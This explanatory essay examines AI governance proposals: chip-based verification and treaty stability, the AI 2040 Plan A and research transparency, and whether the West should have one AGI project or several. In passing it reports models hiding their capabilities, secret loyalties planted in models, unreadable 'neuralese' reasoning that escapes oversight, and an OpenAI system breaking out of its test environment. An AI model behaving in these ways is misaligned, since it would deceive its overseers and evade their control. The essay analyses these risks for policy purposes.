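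An AI treaty would also need a way to check how chips are being used, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*. These would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. This guarantee processor could confirm that a data centre had trained nothing above an agreed size without revealing anything else about the work. It could also block forbidden computations.

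Both sides would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and that every AI chip could carry both and lock if they disagreed. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged ones.

Aarne and Petrie use the term *balance of power guarantees* for promises that no major state will use AI to get far ahead of the others. The table covers the guarantees that directly concern chips and models.

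| Guarantee | How others would check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the compute, data or size of each model | Guarantee processors report on training runs | Better methods, and AI models doing research on chips that aren't training anything |
| Cap on each state's total AI compute | Officials track chips from the factory to the data centre, without special hardware | Hidden chips, and how well each state uses the ones it declares |
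| Cap on measured capability | Each state tests its models on guaranteed chips | Models that hide what they can do, and how many copies a state runs |
| Shared access to leading models | Chips won't run a new model until the other states have it, or states rely on ordinary diplomacy | Models on chips outside the system |
| Mutual veto | Each bloc issues licences without which the others' chips stop | Chips made without the device |

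A cap on total compute is the easiest to check and the closest to the naval treaty. It also limits AI research, unlike a cap on each training run. Under a per-run cap, a state with more chips could keep every run within the limit and use the rest of its chips to run AI systems that look for better methods.

Shared access would narrow the gap most directly. Under the version Aarne and Petrie describe, the follower could run the leader's model privately on its own guaranteed chips, and the leader could not take it back. The follower couldn't copy the weights or strip out the safeguards, which would avoid one of the main dangers of open release. But a chip can't easily verify that its owner has shared a model, and an automatic rule would need a third party that both sides trusted to hold the weights.

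Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use a veto often. It is meant to give the laggard bargaining power, so that the leader slows down or shares. The laggard could also abuse it by stopping work that threatens nobody.

A government could evade any version of the limits by reporting chips as lost and moving them to a secret data centre. Expiring licences would make lost chips useless if the device that enforces them is secure. The millions of chips already in use have no such device, so states would have to register and monitor those chips.

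Aarne and Petrie also discuss *sovereignty guarantees*, a lesser commitment that leading states would prefer. The leader keeps its advantage but promises not to develop weapons that would defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie think a laggard should be wary of this offer, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the laggard would be too weak to object.

### Whether either side would cheat

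Aarne and Petrie test the stability of such an agreement with a simple model of two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one breaks it, both race. Winning the race is worth W, and losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Let p be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the side that cheated first wins if it doesn't. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

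W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

They assume that W is at most 1.5 and p is at least 10%, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. They think quick detection would make it unlikely that a cheater could gain a large enough head start for that.

The result depends heavily on W. At W = 2 the threshold falls to 56%. At W = 5 it is 22%, and each side would do better to cheat even if cheating gave it no head start. Aarne and Petrie say that W would lie between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that range and the view that states mostly want to keep what they have. A government that expected AI to let it dominate the world might well put W much higher.

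Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look sturdier than it is. If losing to the other side were worth 0.5 and W and p kept their original values, the threshold would drop from 74% to 61%.

The leader may also refuse to sign. If the United States thought it had an 80% chance of winning an open race, then with W at 1.5 it would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. China could improve the terms by offering concessions, as the United States and Britain did for Japan.

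Aarne and Petrie tentatively prefer agreements that use chips only to report, rather than to enforce the rules. If a state breaks a reporting agreement, its rival can respond at once because its own chips are unrestricted. Under an enforcement agreement, a state that secretly bypassed the restrictions would face a rival whose chips were still restricted, and it might be able to block any update that would lift those restrictions.

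### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states can restrain each other without a treaty, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. The paper compares this restraint to nuclear deterrence and calls it *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state seemed about to use AI to gain control over the others, they would sabotage its project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and then attack power plants or data centres. Since every state expects this, none should try to gain such control.

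In this view, even the American lead that Anthropic wants might provoke an attack if it grew fast enough. The threat of attack limits how far ahead a leader dares to go, but it doesn't help a country that is behind catch up. The limit is also vague. A missile launch is unmistakable, but states have no agreed way to tell when an AI project is close to dominance, so a state could strike too late or attack a project that was no threat. Aarne and Petrie present their veto over chips as a less dangerous version of the same idea.

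### Equal compute and unequal methods

All these schemes treat compute as a good stand-in for capability, and recent evidence from Anthropic weakens that assumption. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The withdrawn diffusion rule would have controlled exports of closed models' weights only above that figure, and a treaty with the same threshold would miss most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic now wants American regulation to start at 10^25 operations, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish explains in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

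Running at a third of their theoretical speed, about 39,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 3,900 chips. The chips that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for 17 of the larger runs at once. If monitoring under a treaty missed a few per cent of China's or America's chips, it could therefore also miss the training of a frontier model.

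The difficulty with capping measured capability instead is choosing the measure. One candidate is *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training on tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures that Kaplan used to test it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored about 15 points higher on Epoch's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, so a limit on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

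Even if chips were counted perfectly, equal numbers of them would not keep two countries level if one had better methods. If one side's methods became three times as efficient each year and the other's twice as efficient, after two years the first side would get 2.25 times as much out of identical hardware. The mismatch between American developers' compute and their scores suggests that such differences already exist.

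Developers also need compute to find better methods, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With equal labour, a 16-fold advantage in research compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that extra compute accounts for much of the speed-up at Anthropic that METR attributed to AI, and that this favours limits on research compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help only in very large training runs. A cap on the size of runs would therefore hold back part of the algorithmic gain as well.

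A cap on all AI compute, including compute used for research, would therefore slow the leader's algorithmic progress as well as its training. It would not remove differences in the quality of research labour, which increasingly depends on the quality of each side's AI. In Tadepalli's model, a country whose researchers and AI systems were twice as productive would still progress about 1.5 times as fast with equal chips.

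Sharing the methods would remove much of that difference, and Plan A in the scenario *AI 2040* combines published research with joint control of chips. The plan relies on supervising every cluster large enough to exploit that research. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures mean unsupervised clusters will soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing only most of its models, and that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

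## AI 2040's proposal to publish all frontier research

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed current proposal for making leading developers share their advances. Its six authors wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which is run by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended either in human extinction or with a tiny group holding power for good. *AI 2040* describes what its authors think governments should do instead, and they call it "the least bad plan we currently know of."

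The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out several plans and recommends Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that postpones superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, until 2040. Without the plan, companies would build superintelligence in 2030. *AI 2040* assumes that Washington follows its recommendation, but tries to predict realistically what would happen next. In the scenario, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

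### The deal on chips

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Both governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check.

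Chips already in use are harder to control. Most of them sit in data centres too big to hide, and officials would trace the rest through sales records. AI 2040 estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would then move the chips to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors could inspect them and devices would report how the chips were being used. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology needs another one or two years of work.

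In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5% would be 3 million, well above OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing, since smugglers don't keep honest sales records. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is below 3 million, but smuggling could grow with the market.

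Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models at the licensed sites. The models would have to stay under a capability ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same time and rate.

### What the public would see

AI 2040 calls its sharing rule *total research transparency*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that this roughly means anyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run.

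The rule requires two kinds of data centre. *Inference centres* would only run approved models for customers. They would accept any request but send out only the model's answers, so that the weights stay inside. *Research centres* would handle training and experiments. Technology companies would still own them, but several companies' centres would share one campus, and American and Chinese monitors would make sure that each company recorded everything it did.

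A research centre would keep its records in three databases. The first would hold the weights, some of the training data and a few technical settings, and nobody, including the company's own staff, could look inside it. The second would hold everything else, including code, the instructions given to AI systems and the reasoning those systems write out as they work. The public couldn't browse it but could request anything in it. Requested material would go into the third database, which would be open to the whole world and would also record everything that researchers outside the centre do with its computers.

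Besides reading the published research, anyone could buy computing time in a research centre and have the same access as the company's researchers. A university could run experiments on a half-trained model, watch the training as it happened, or have an AI go through the records and write a report. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights." This slightly overstates the proposal, since much of the training data would also stay private.

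To protect model weights from theft, AI 2040 proposes limiting the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second, or about 32 terabytes a year, and auctioning that capacity. Alexander writes that stealing a model over the network would take decades, which would be true of a model with several hundred terabytes of weights. Stealing Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would take 16 days if a thief had the whole channel. For a model of that size, publishing everything that leaves the centre is better protection, because the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research records.

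### Four degrees of openness

AI 2040 compares total research transparency with three alternatives. Under *filtered transparency*, researchers and computers are inside a guarded perimeter. American and Chinese auditors see enough to check compliance with the deal, and the public gets reports that both sides have redacted and approved. Researchers may go home, and AI 2040 expects most leaks to happen that way, because people can memorise a good idea. Under *algorithmic security*, researchers and auditors stay inside for long periods and can tell the outside world almost nothing. The third alternative, *shut it all down*, bans AI research that needs a lot of compute.

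The table gives estimates by the authors, who call the figures for leaked methods very rough and say they aren't security experts. The last two columns come from *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the authors.

| Option | Progress in methods and data that would leak | Share of all AI progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that the public would get |
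|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% |
| Shut it all down | Nothing new to leak | Not estimated | Not estimated |

The middle column follows from the simple assumption that half of AI progress comes from methods and data and half from the compute used in training. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of that compute. Under total research transparency, the author expects 10% of the value of the weights to leak, so secret projects could use half of 67% plus half of 10%, or about 38%.

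If these guesses are roughly right, guarding research isn't worthwhile unless security is extremely strict. Filtered transparency would still leak nearly half of all progress in methods and data. Full publication would release another 20 percentage points and more than double what the public learns about safety. AI 2040 recommends full publication on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater concern than secret projects. Someone more worried about secret projects could accept the same estimates and prefer algorithmic security.

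### How publishing would bring rivals level

*AI 2040* argues that better methods are the main advantage leading AI companies have over their competitors. If every method is public, a newcomer needs only the money to buy compute to build a frontier model. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* predicts an industry like car making or telecoms, with many suppliers in many countries. Slower progress also helps, because it gives companies and countries that are behind more time to catch up.

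The ceiling on capability probably matters as much for parity as publishing the research does. If the leaders have to wait at a fixed level, a follower six months behind catches up in about six months, as long as it has enough compute and isn't slowed down itself. Without the ceiling, it might never catch up.

Publishing all frontier research would still leave some inequality in data and compute. AI 2040 expects a third of the progress in methods and data not to leak, largely because it consists of big datasets that stay private. Competitors couldn't copy these datasets, so companies would probably compete on data, much as naval powers turned to cruisers after a treaty limited their battleships. Compute would also be unequal at first because the United States starts far ahead. Under the ceiling, a company with more chips couldn't build a better model than its rivals, but it could run more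 copies of the same one.

Publishing all research would also change companies' incentives. AI 2040 gives the example of *neuralese*, its word for AI reasoning that takes place in internal numbers instead of readable sentences. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, because people can check it for signs of bad intentions. But each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival develops it first. If all research were public, a company that developed neuralese would give up this safety benefit for an advantage that every other company could copy at once. Under filtered transparency, a company would still have a reason to develop neuralese in private and persuade the government that it was harmless.

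This agrees with Gan's model of competing labs, in which publishing every finding immediately removes the contest. The reward for discovering a method would fall close to zero. That was the usual objection to forcing a company to share its inventions, but it is an advantage here because the proposal is meant to reduce the number of new methods. AI 2040 acknowledges that other motives would remain. Many researchers enjoy making AI more capable, and companies might still want better models to make the whole industry bigger.

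Bostrom warned in 2016 that under openness a leader could not pause without losing its lead. In Plan A no company has to pause alone, because the governments hold all companies to the same limit. The safety of a close race therefore depends almost entirely on the governments' deal. If the deal failed, the world would have more frontier developers than before, with similar capabilities.

Cotra likes the idea for a different reason. She recently helped produce METR's report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their models, and she says it was hard to get information. Her team had to show in advance that each question was relevant to that risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company how it trains its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could black out whatever they liked. One METR employee who spent three weeks testing safeguards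 inside a company had to hide his reactions in meetings with his own manager. A friend compared the questionnaire to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

If all research were open, outsiders wouldn't need to know in advance which facts would matter. Researchers at rival companies, who understand the work best and have the strongest motive to complain, could point out a broken rule immediately. Outsiders could also see whether a company had trained a model to secretly serve its owners.

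### Open methods and closed weights

AI 2040 also proposes a ban on new advanced open-weight models. It calls for securing the weights of advanced models even against government spies, because leaked weights would speed up secret projects and help criminals.

Plan A would nearly reverse how openness works now. Moonshot and DeepSeek would publish their experiments but keep their model weights private. A company that can afford to train its own model would gain, while a hospital or small business that runs someone else's model on its own computers would lose. The plan would therefore create more frontier developers, but everyone else would have to rent access to their models.

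*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a long critique by a LessWrong user, objects to the ban on these grounds. A medium-sized company can keep its data private by running an open model on its own servers, and customers can choose suppliers who promise not to look at their data. The critic thinks such options help even people who never use them. Strong encryption is similar, because when many people use it, nobody becomes a suspect for using it.

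Kokotajlo replied that Plan A "would still work OK without the open-weights ban." When another commenter predicted that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, one of the authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. This is a large concession, since it means the ban protects against misuse but is not essential to the deal. The critic expects governments to ban open weights with or without a deal.

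Publishing the methods also weakens the ban. Anyone with a model's full training method, similar data and enough chips can train a comparable model and have their own weights. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, for example, could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. The ban would therefore work only as long as the controls on chips did.

### Help for secret projects

Alexander's support for the plan is somewhat surprising because in 2015 he criticized OpenAI's promise of openness, arguing that a careless Dr. Amoral could download whatever the careful Dr. Good published. Under Plan A, Dr. Amoral can still read everything but can't buy a large number of chips without a licence.

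A competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could still divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence, according to the AI Futures Project's estimates. This range is quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions by one of the authors. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a central estimate of about 0.5%, and its author thinks an American effort could hide a similar amount. On the scenario's figures, 0.5% would be a million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

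Legal research would have roughly a hundred times as much compute as a secret project. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo roughly guessed that a tenth of the compute makes AI research about three times slower, so a hundredth would make it about ten times slower. A secret project working alone would fall far behind, but under total research transparency it could read the results of everyone else's experiments as soon as they appeared.

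AI 2040 deals with leaks mainly by leaving less to leak. The two governments would hold back new algorithms and let AI improve mostly through more compute, which a spy can't copy. Where they allowed new methods, they would favour ones that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks or techniques that work only in very large training runs. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would then need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, which is one reason the scenario ends the delay in 2040.

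*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the projects under the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%. That is high for a plan meant to be safe, but the author worries more about the deal itself. Another member of the team gives it a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously decaying within ten years.

Some readers would rather restrict research than publish it. One, commenting on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement, argued that a published algorithm might eventually be efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on big data centres useless. He pointed out that most progress in AI came from researchers giving ideas away, as Google did when it published the transformer that OpenAI and Anthropic later built on. He wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge,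 like those that cover nuclear weapons and military radar, and wanted American and Chinese officials to work in each other's laboratories.

One author replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if there were the political will. Another commenter argued that if officials from both countries sat in every laboratory, both governments would learn any dangerous algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Secrecy would then keep the algorithm from small groups but not from the two governments most able to hide a project. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest if one expects someone to discover a dangerous algorithm that runs on ordinary computers, which nobody has yet done.

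Letting compute grow while holding back algorithms creates another danger. Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder." If the deal collapsed after a few years, each side might own a hundred times as much compute as at the start, and Kokotajlo guesses the race would restart about ten times faster. To prevent this, AI 2040 proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. New data centres would contain switches that let either government disable them. The United States would build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where neither could defend them. If the deal failed, the owners would destroy their machines before the other side could seize them, and both countries would return to an agreed stock of chips in roughly the same proportions as before.

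However, nobody could take back the published methods. If the deal collapsed, the United States would regain much of its advantage in compute but not in methods, so China would be relatively stronger than before the deal. One of the authors agrees in *Additional research for Plan A* that governments could limit compute instead of algorithms, which would be easier to enforce and would leave nothing to fuel rapid progress if the deal failed.

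### What happens to safety research

A company that publishes all its research can't privately test its model for bad behaviour and fix what it finds. AI 2040 acknowledges that this could lead to "safety theater," in which companies avoid studies that might embarrass them and do research for show. Filtered transparency would have less of this problem, because only auditors and a few competitors would see the results. The plan already contains a partial remedy, because outsiders such as universities and rivals could buy access to the same models and run tests that the company avoided. Somebody would have to pay for the computing time, though, and the company's own staff would usually know best where to look for problems.

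Sharing everything also removes the profit from safety research. A company that spent heavily on a way to make AI more honest would give it to its competitors the same day. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests large public subsidies for this work. Another possibility is to grant patents of variable length on safety techniques, which would let the inventor deploy a more capable model than its rivals for a while. This would bring back a small lead. It would also give companies a reason to exaggerate what their techniques could do, so regulators would have to judge the claims before granting a patent. Public money seems simpler, though officials would still have to decide which research deserved it.

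### Settling disputes

AI 2040 gives little detail on how governments would decide what to ban. In its example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards an AI that keeps learning after release. Such an AI would be very valuable but would undermine the safety checks companies carry out before release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, governments ban whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout," considers unsafe.

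*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this is half a deal. A treaty normally narrows the room for bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is meant to do. Plan A would give each country a switch that could cripple the other's economy, with no agreed steps to take before using it. The critic asks whether the plan would mean regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He doubts that the gap is an oversight, because a procedure that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

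He also doubts that the threat of destruction would work as it does with nuclear weapons. As with deterrence by sabotage, neither side would have a clear signal that an AI project had become dangerous. One side might even gain by pressing the switch. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, destroying everyone's chips would leave China ahead.

Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one. Even without it, he argued, open research and the threat of destruction would be a great improvement on the present, in which governments have neither. He may be right, but governments would have to sign the deal first, and the missing procedure gives them a reason to hesitate. The 1922 naval treaty avoided this problem by writing the tonnages into its text, so nobody had to negotiate over each ship. An AI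 treaty could specify amounts of compute in the same way, but it could hardly list every dangerous training method in advance, since many of them don't exist yet.

### Whether anyone would agree

The companies with the best methods have the most to lose from publishing them. Cotra says the plan would force the world's most powerful companies to wipe out intellectual property of enormous value and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker arrangement, based on outside auditors with more access than they have now. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that companies might have a legal claim to compensation and suggests a compromise in which they publish everything as detailed patents that rivals can't use for some time. This would keep most of the benefit for oversight, but developers would take longer to reach comparable levels.

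Governments would also object. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would refuse the terms that would make the deal attractive to China: American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. If the deal instead protected a large American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China down. Good verification can't remove this conflict, because being able to check that the other side is keeping its promises doesn't make the deal worth accepting.

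China might not want the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that American models are only about eight months ahead, while China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. It questions whether a confident, rising power would accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid a defeat that it may not expect. Kokotajlo replied that the country that is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. But both countries would have to agree, and his argument only explains why the one that is behind would want to.

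Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He told Lawfare that he now thinks serious American regulation should come first. Voters already want it, and China would be more likely to join rules that the United States had already adopted for itself. That order would affect sharing, because American companies would be publishing their research while Chinese companies could read it without publishing their own.

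He puts the chance of Plan A at 18%, up from 15% before a July incident in which an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a "fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

### Who could read the queries

The objection about surveillance concerns ordinary users more than developers. Inspectors need to know that an inference centre isn't secretly training a model, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan would give governments physical access to readable data there. It warns that a state could then read almost anything people ask an AI, at a time when people use AI for nearly everything.

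The plan allows some private use, in which the operator keeps no record. The critic reports a worldwide cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents for fully private use. Another 100 million could run under a weaker guarantee, with some records kept at random, and up to 100 billion would have no privacy guarantee. At those limits, one chip in a million would be fully private. Only AI models behind the frontier would qualify. Work in dangerous fields, such as research that could help someone engineer a pandemic, would always leave records, which guards would carry to the research centres for safety researchers to study.

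Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the proposed rules resemble those for many ordinary products. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. That is a fair reply to people who call any control of chips tyranny, but it doesn't address who could read customers' conversations. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers' queries would be no more exposed than they are today. A commenter on the critique partly agreed, because the American government can already demand records from AI companies. Another replied that the government currently has to ask a company and give a reason, and that equipment in the data centre would let it skip both.

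The same published methods could help protect privacy. If companies can't sell a more capable model than their rivals, some may compete on privacy instead, and people could choose a supplier in a country they trust. The critic doubts that the United States, China or the European Union would compete to protect foreigners' privacy.

Kokotajlo said that the plan would also work with a much larger share of private use. However, inspectors would know less about chips that run without records, so they would need another way to verify that nobody was using those chips for forbidden research.

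## One Western project or several

Plan A would spread frontier development over dozens of companies. Some people instead want to merge the leading developers into one government-backed project, which would end the race and any parity among them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes what such a merger would change. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI, revised the note in March 2025 and calls it rough.

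Hadshar and Davidson use "single project" to mean that only one organisation does *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on text. The US government could create a single project by merging the existing developers or closing all but the leader. "Western" in practice means American, because Hadshar and Davidson saw no plausible builder of AGI outside the United States and China.

### Racing, power and theft

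A single project would have no Western competitor to beat. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to reduce racing, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without a merger. A merger would also remove the benefits of competition, which leads developers to look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals.

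It is unclear whether merging the American AI developers would ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling American compute could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. And if Washington had merged the developers to beat China, it would find a pause politically hard, however long the lead.

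They are more confident that one project would concentrate power, though unsure how much. The project would have more resources than any one developer has now, and no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. Without rivals, it would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can work closely with one project but hardly with five.

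Hadshar and Davidson worry most about a coup. The people running the project could give its models *secret loyalties*, meaning hidden biases in favour of a person or small group, and few outsiders would be able to find them. If AI was making the economy grow explosively, a group that took over the US government this way might hold power permanently. They note that competition can also raise the risk, because a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the checks that would catch such loyalties.

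They are also unsure whether a single project would make theft more or less likely. It would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. Hadshar adds that merging three laboratories with 100 employees each could produce one project with 1,000, any of whom could leak. A merger would probably stop minor thieves more reliably than it would stop China, which is among the most capable attackers and has the most to gain.

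### Why they lean towards several

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest claim is that nobody should be very confident a merger would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad, because it would concentrate power. They think regulation can handle racing among American companies, and that the government can protect several companies from theft. But they have seen no plan that would reliably stop a merged project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. The government could order the project to sell access to its models, but it could also cancel the order, whereas a company with rivals has to sell access to survive.

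This judgement depends on how one ranks the dangers. The two put the chance of catastrophe from *misaligned* AI, which doesn't act as its developers intend, below 10%, and say they haven't modelled the trade-off. Someone who put that chance at 50% could accept the rest of the note and still prefer one project, if a merger would make misalignment less likely.

They also reject the view that a merger is coming anyway. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. They take more seriously the possibility that one developer will get far ahead once AI does the research. To prevent that, they suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader could also be required to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of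 the *effective compute* of its best one, a measure that counts better methods as extra compute. Anthropic and OpenAI are about level now, so such a rule would have little effect between them, but it would limit how far ahead either could get.

### More projects, more chances of a bad system

The note's readers on the forum LessWrong raised the strongest objections, in the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project*. One commenter compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems, with each project adding another draw. The commenter thought a bad draw does more harm than a good draw does good, because people die easily and can be threatened, which gives attackers the advantage over defenders. On this view, an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would help very little. The argument applies even if the projects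 don't race, since more projects still mean more draws.

Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to get alignment right, and that adding a second or third project might not make things worse. She worried more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson thought one responsible laboratory could change what all the others do. It could share an alignment method that works on more capable systems, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AIs to seek power, or show that careful development is worthwhile.

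The commenter thought a shared alignment method had a 75% chance of meaningfully reducing the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that companies would give rivals something so valuable. Davidson conceded that the good laboratory's advantage could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. He later wrote that he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

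John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that a merged project would probably be much slower. His example was nuclear fusion, where the many small projects of the 1960s gave way to a few large ones built around a single design. Another commenter replied that fusion had lacked the necessary magnets and electronics. If Wentworth is right, a merger should appeal more to people who want more time for safety work and less to people who want to stay ahead of China.

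### Whether a good system can stop a bad one

Some arithmetic helps explain how Davidson could prefer two projects to either one or six. Suppose each project independently has an 80% chance of building an aligned system. With four projects, there is a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that at least one system is aligned and a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one is misaligned. The first number matters if a single good system can contain all the bad ones, and the second matters if a single bad system is enough for catastrophe.

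The truth may lie between these extremes. An outcome counts as a failure if every system is misaligned, or if the aligned systems don't contain the misaligned ones. The last two columns of the table show the chance of failure if containment works 60% or 90% of the time.

| Projects | At least one aligned | At least one misaligned | Failure, containment 60% | Failure, containment 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
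| 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 49% | 20% | 6% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 59% | 24% | 6% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 74% | 30% | 7% |

Most of the benefit of having several projects comes from the second and third, which make it unlikely that every system is bad. Later projects mainly add bad systems for the good ones to contain. Four projects do better than one only if containment works at least two thirds of the time.

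The table understates the risk of having several projects because it ignores racing. If competition lowered each project's chance of success from 80% to 70%, two projects would fail 26% of the time with containment at 60%, compared with 20% for a single careful project. In another respect the table overstates the risk, because it assumes that five good systems are no better than one at containing a bad system, which seems unlikely.

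Containing a bad system also requires good systems that are about as capable, so the argument for several projects is a reason to keep them at comparable levels. Even then, as with open models, an engineered virus would be much harder to defend against than an attack on software.

### Models that fail together

The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently. Developers who hire from the same pool of researchers, train on much of the same text and read the same papers will probably make some of the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time the four systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that all four are misaligned then rises from 0.16% to 10%. The chance that at least one is misaligned falls from 59% to 40%, because the systems also succeed together more often. With containment at 90%, the chance of failure rises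 from 6% to 13%, and it would approach that of a single project as the systems became more alike.

Existing models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several datasets and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors, which is a problem for a plan that relies on the strongest models to check each other.

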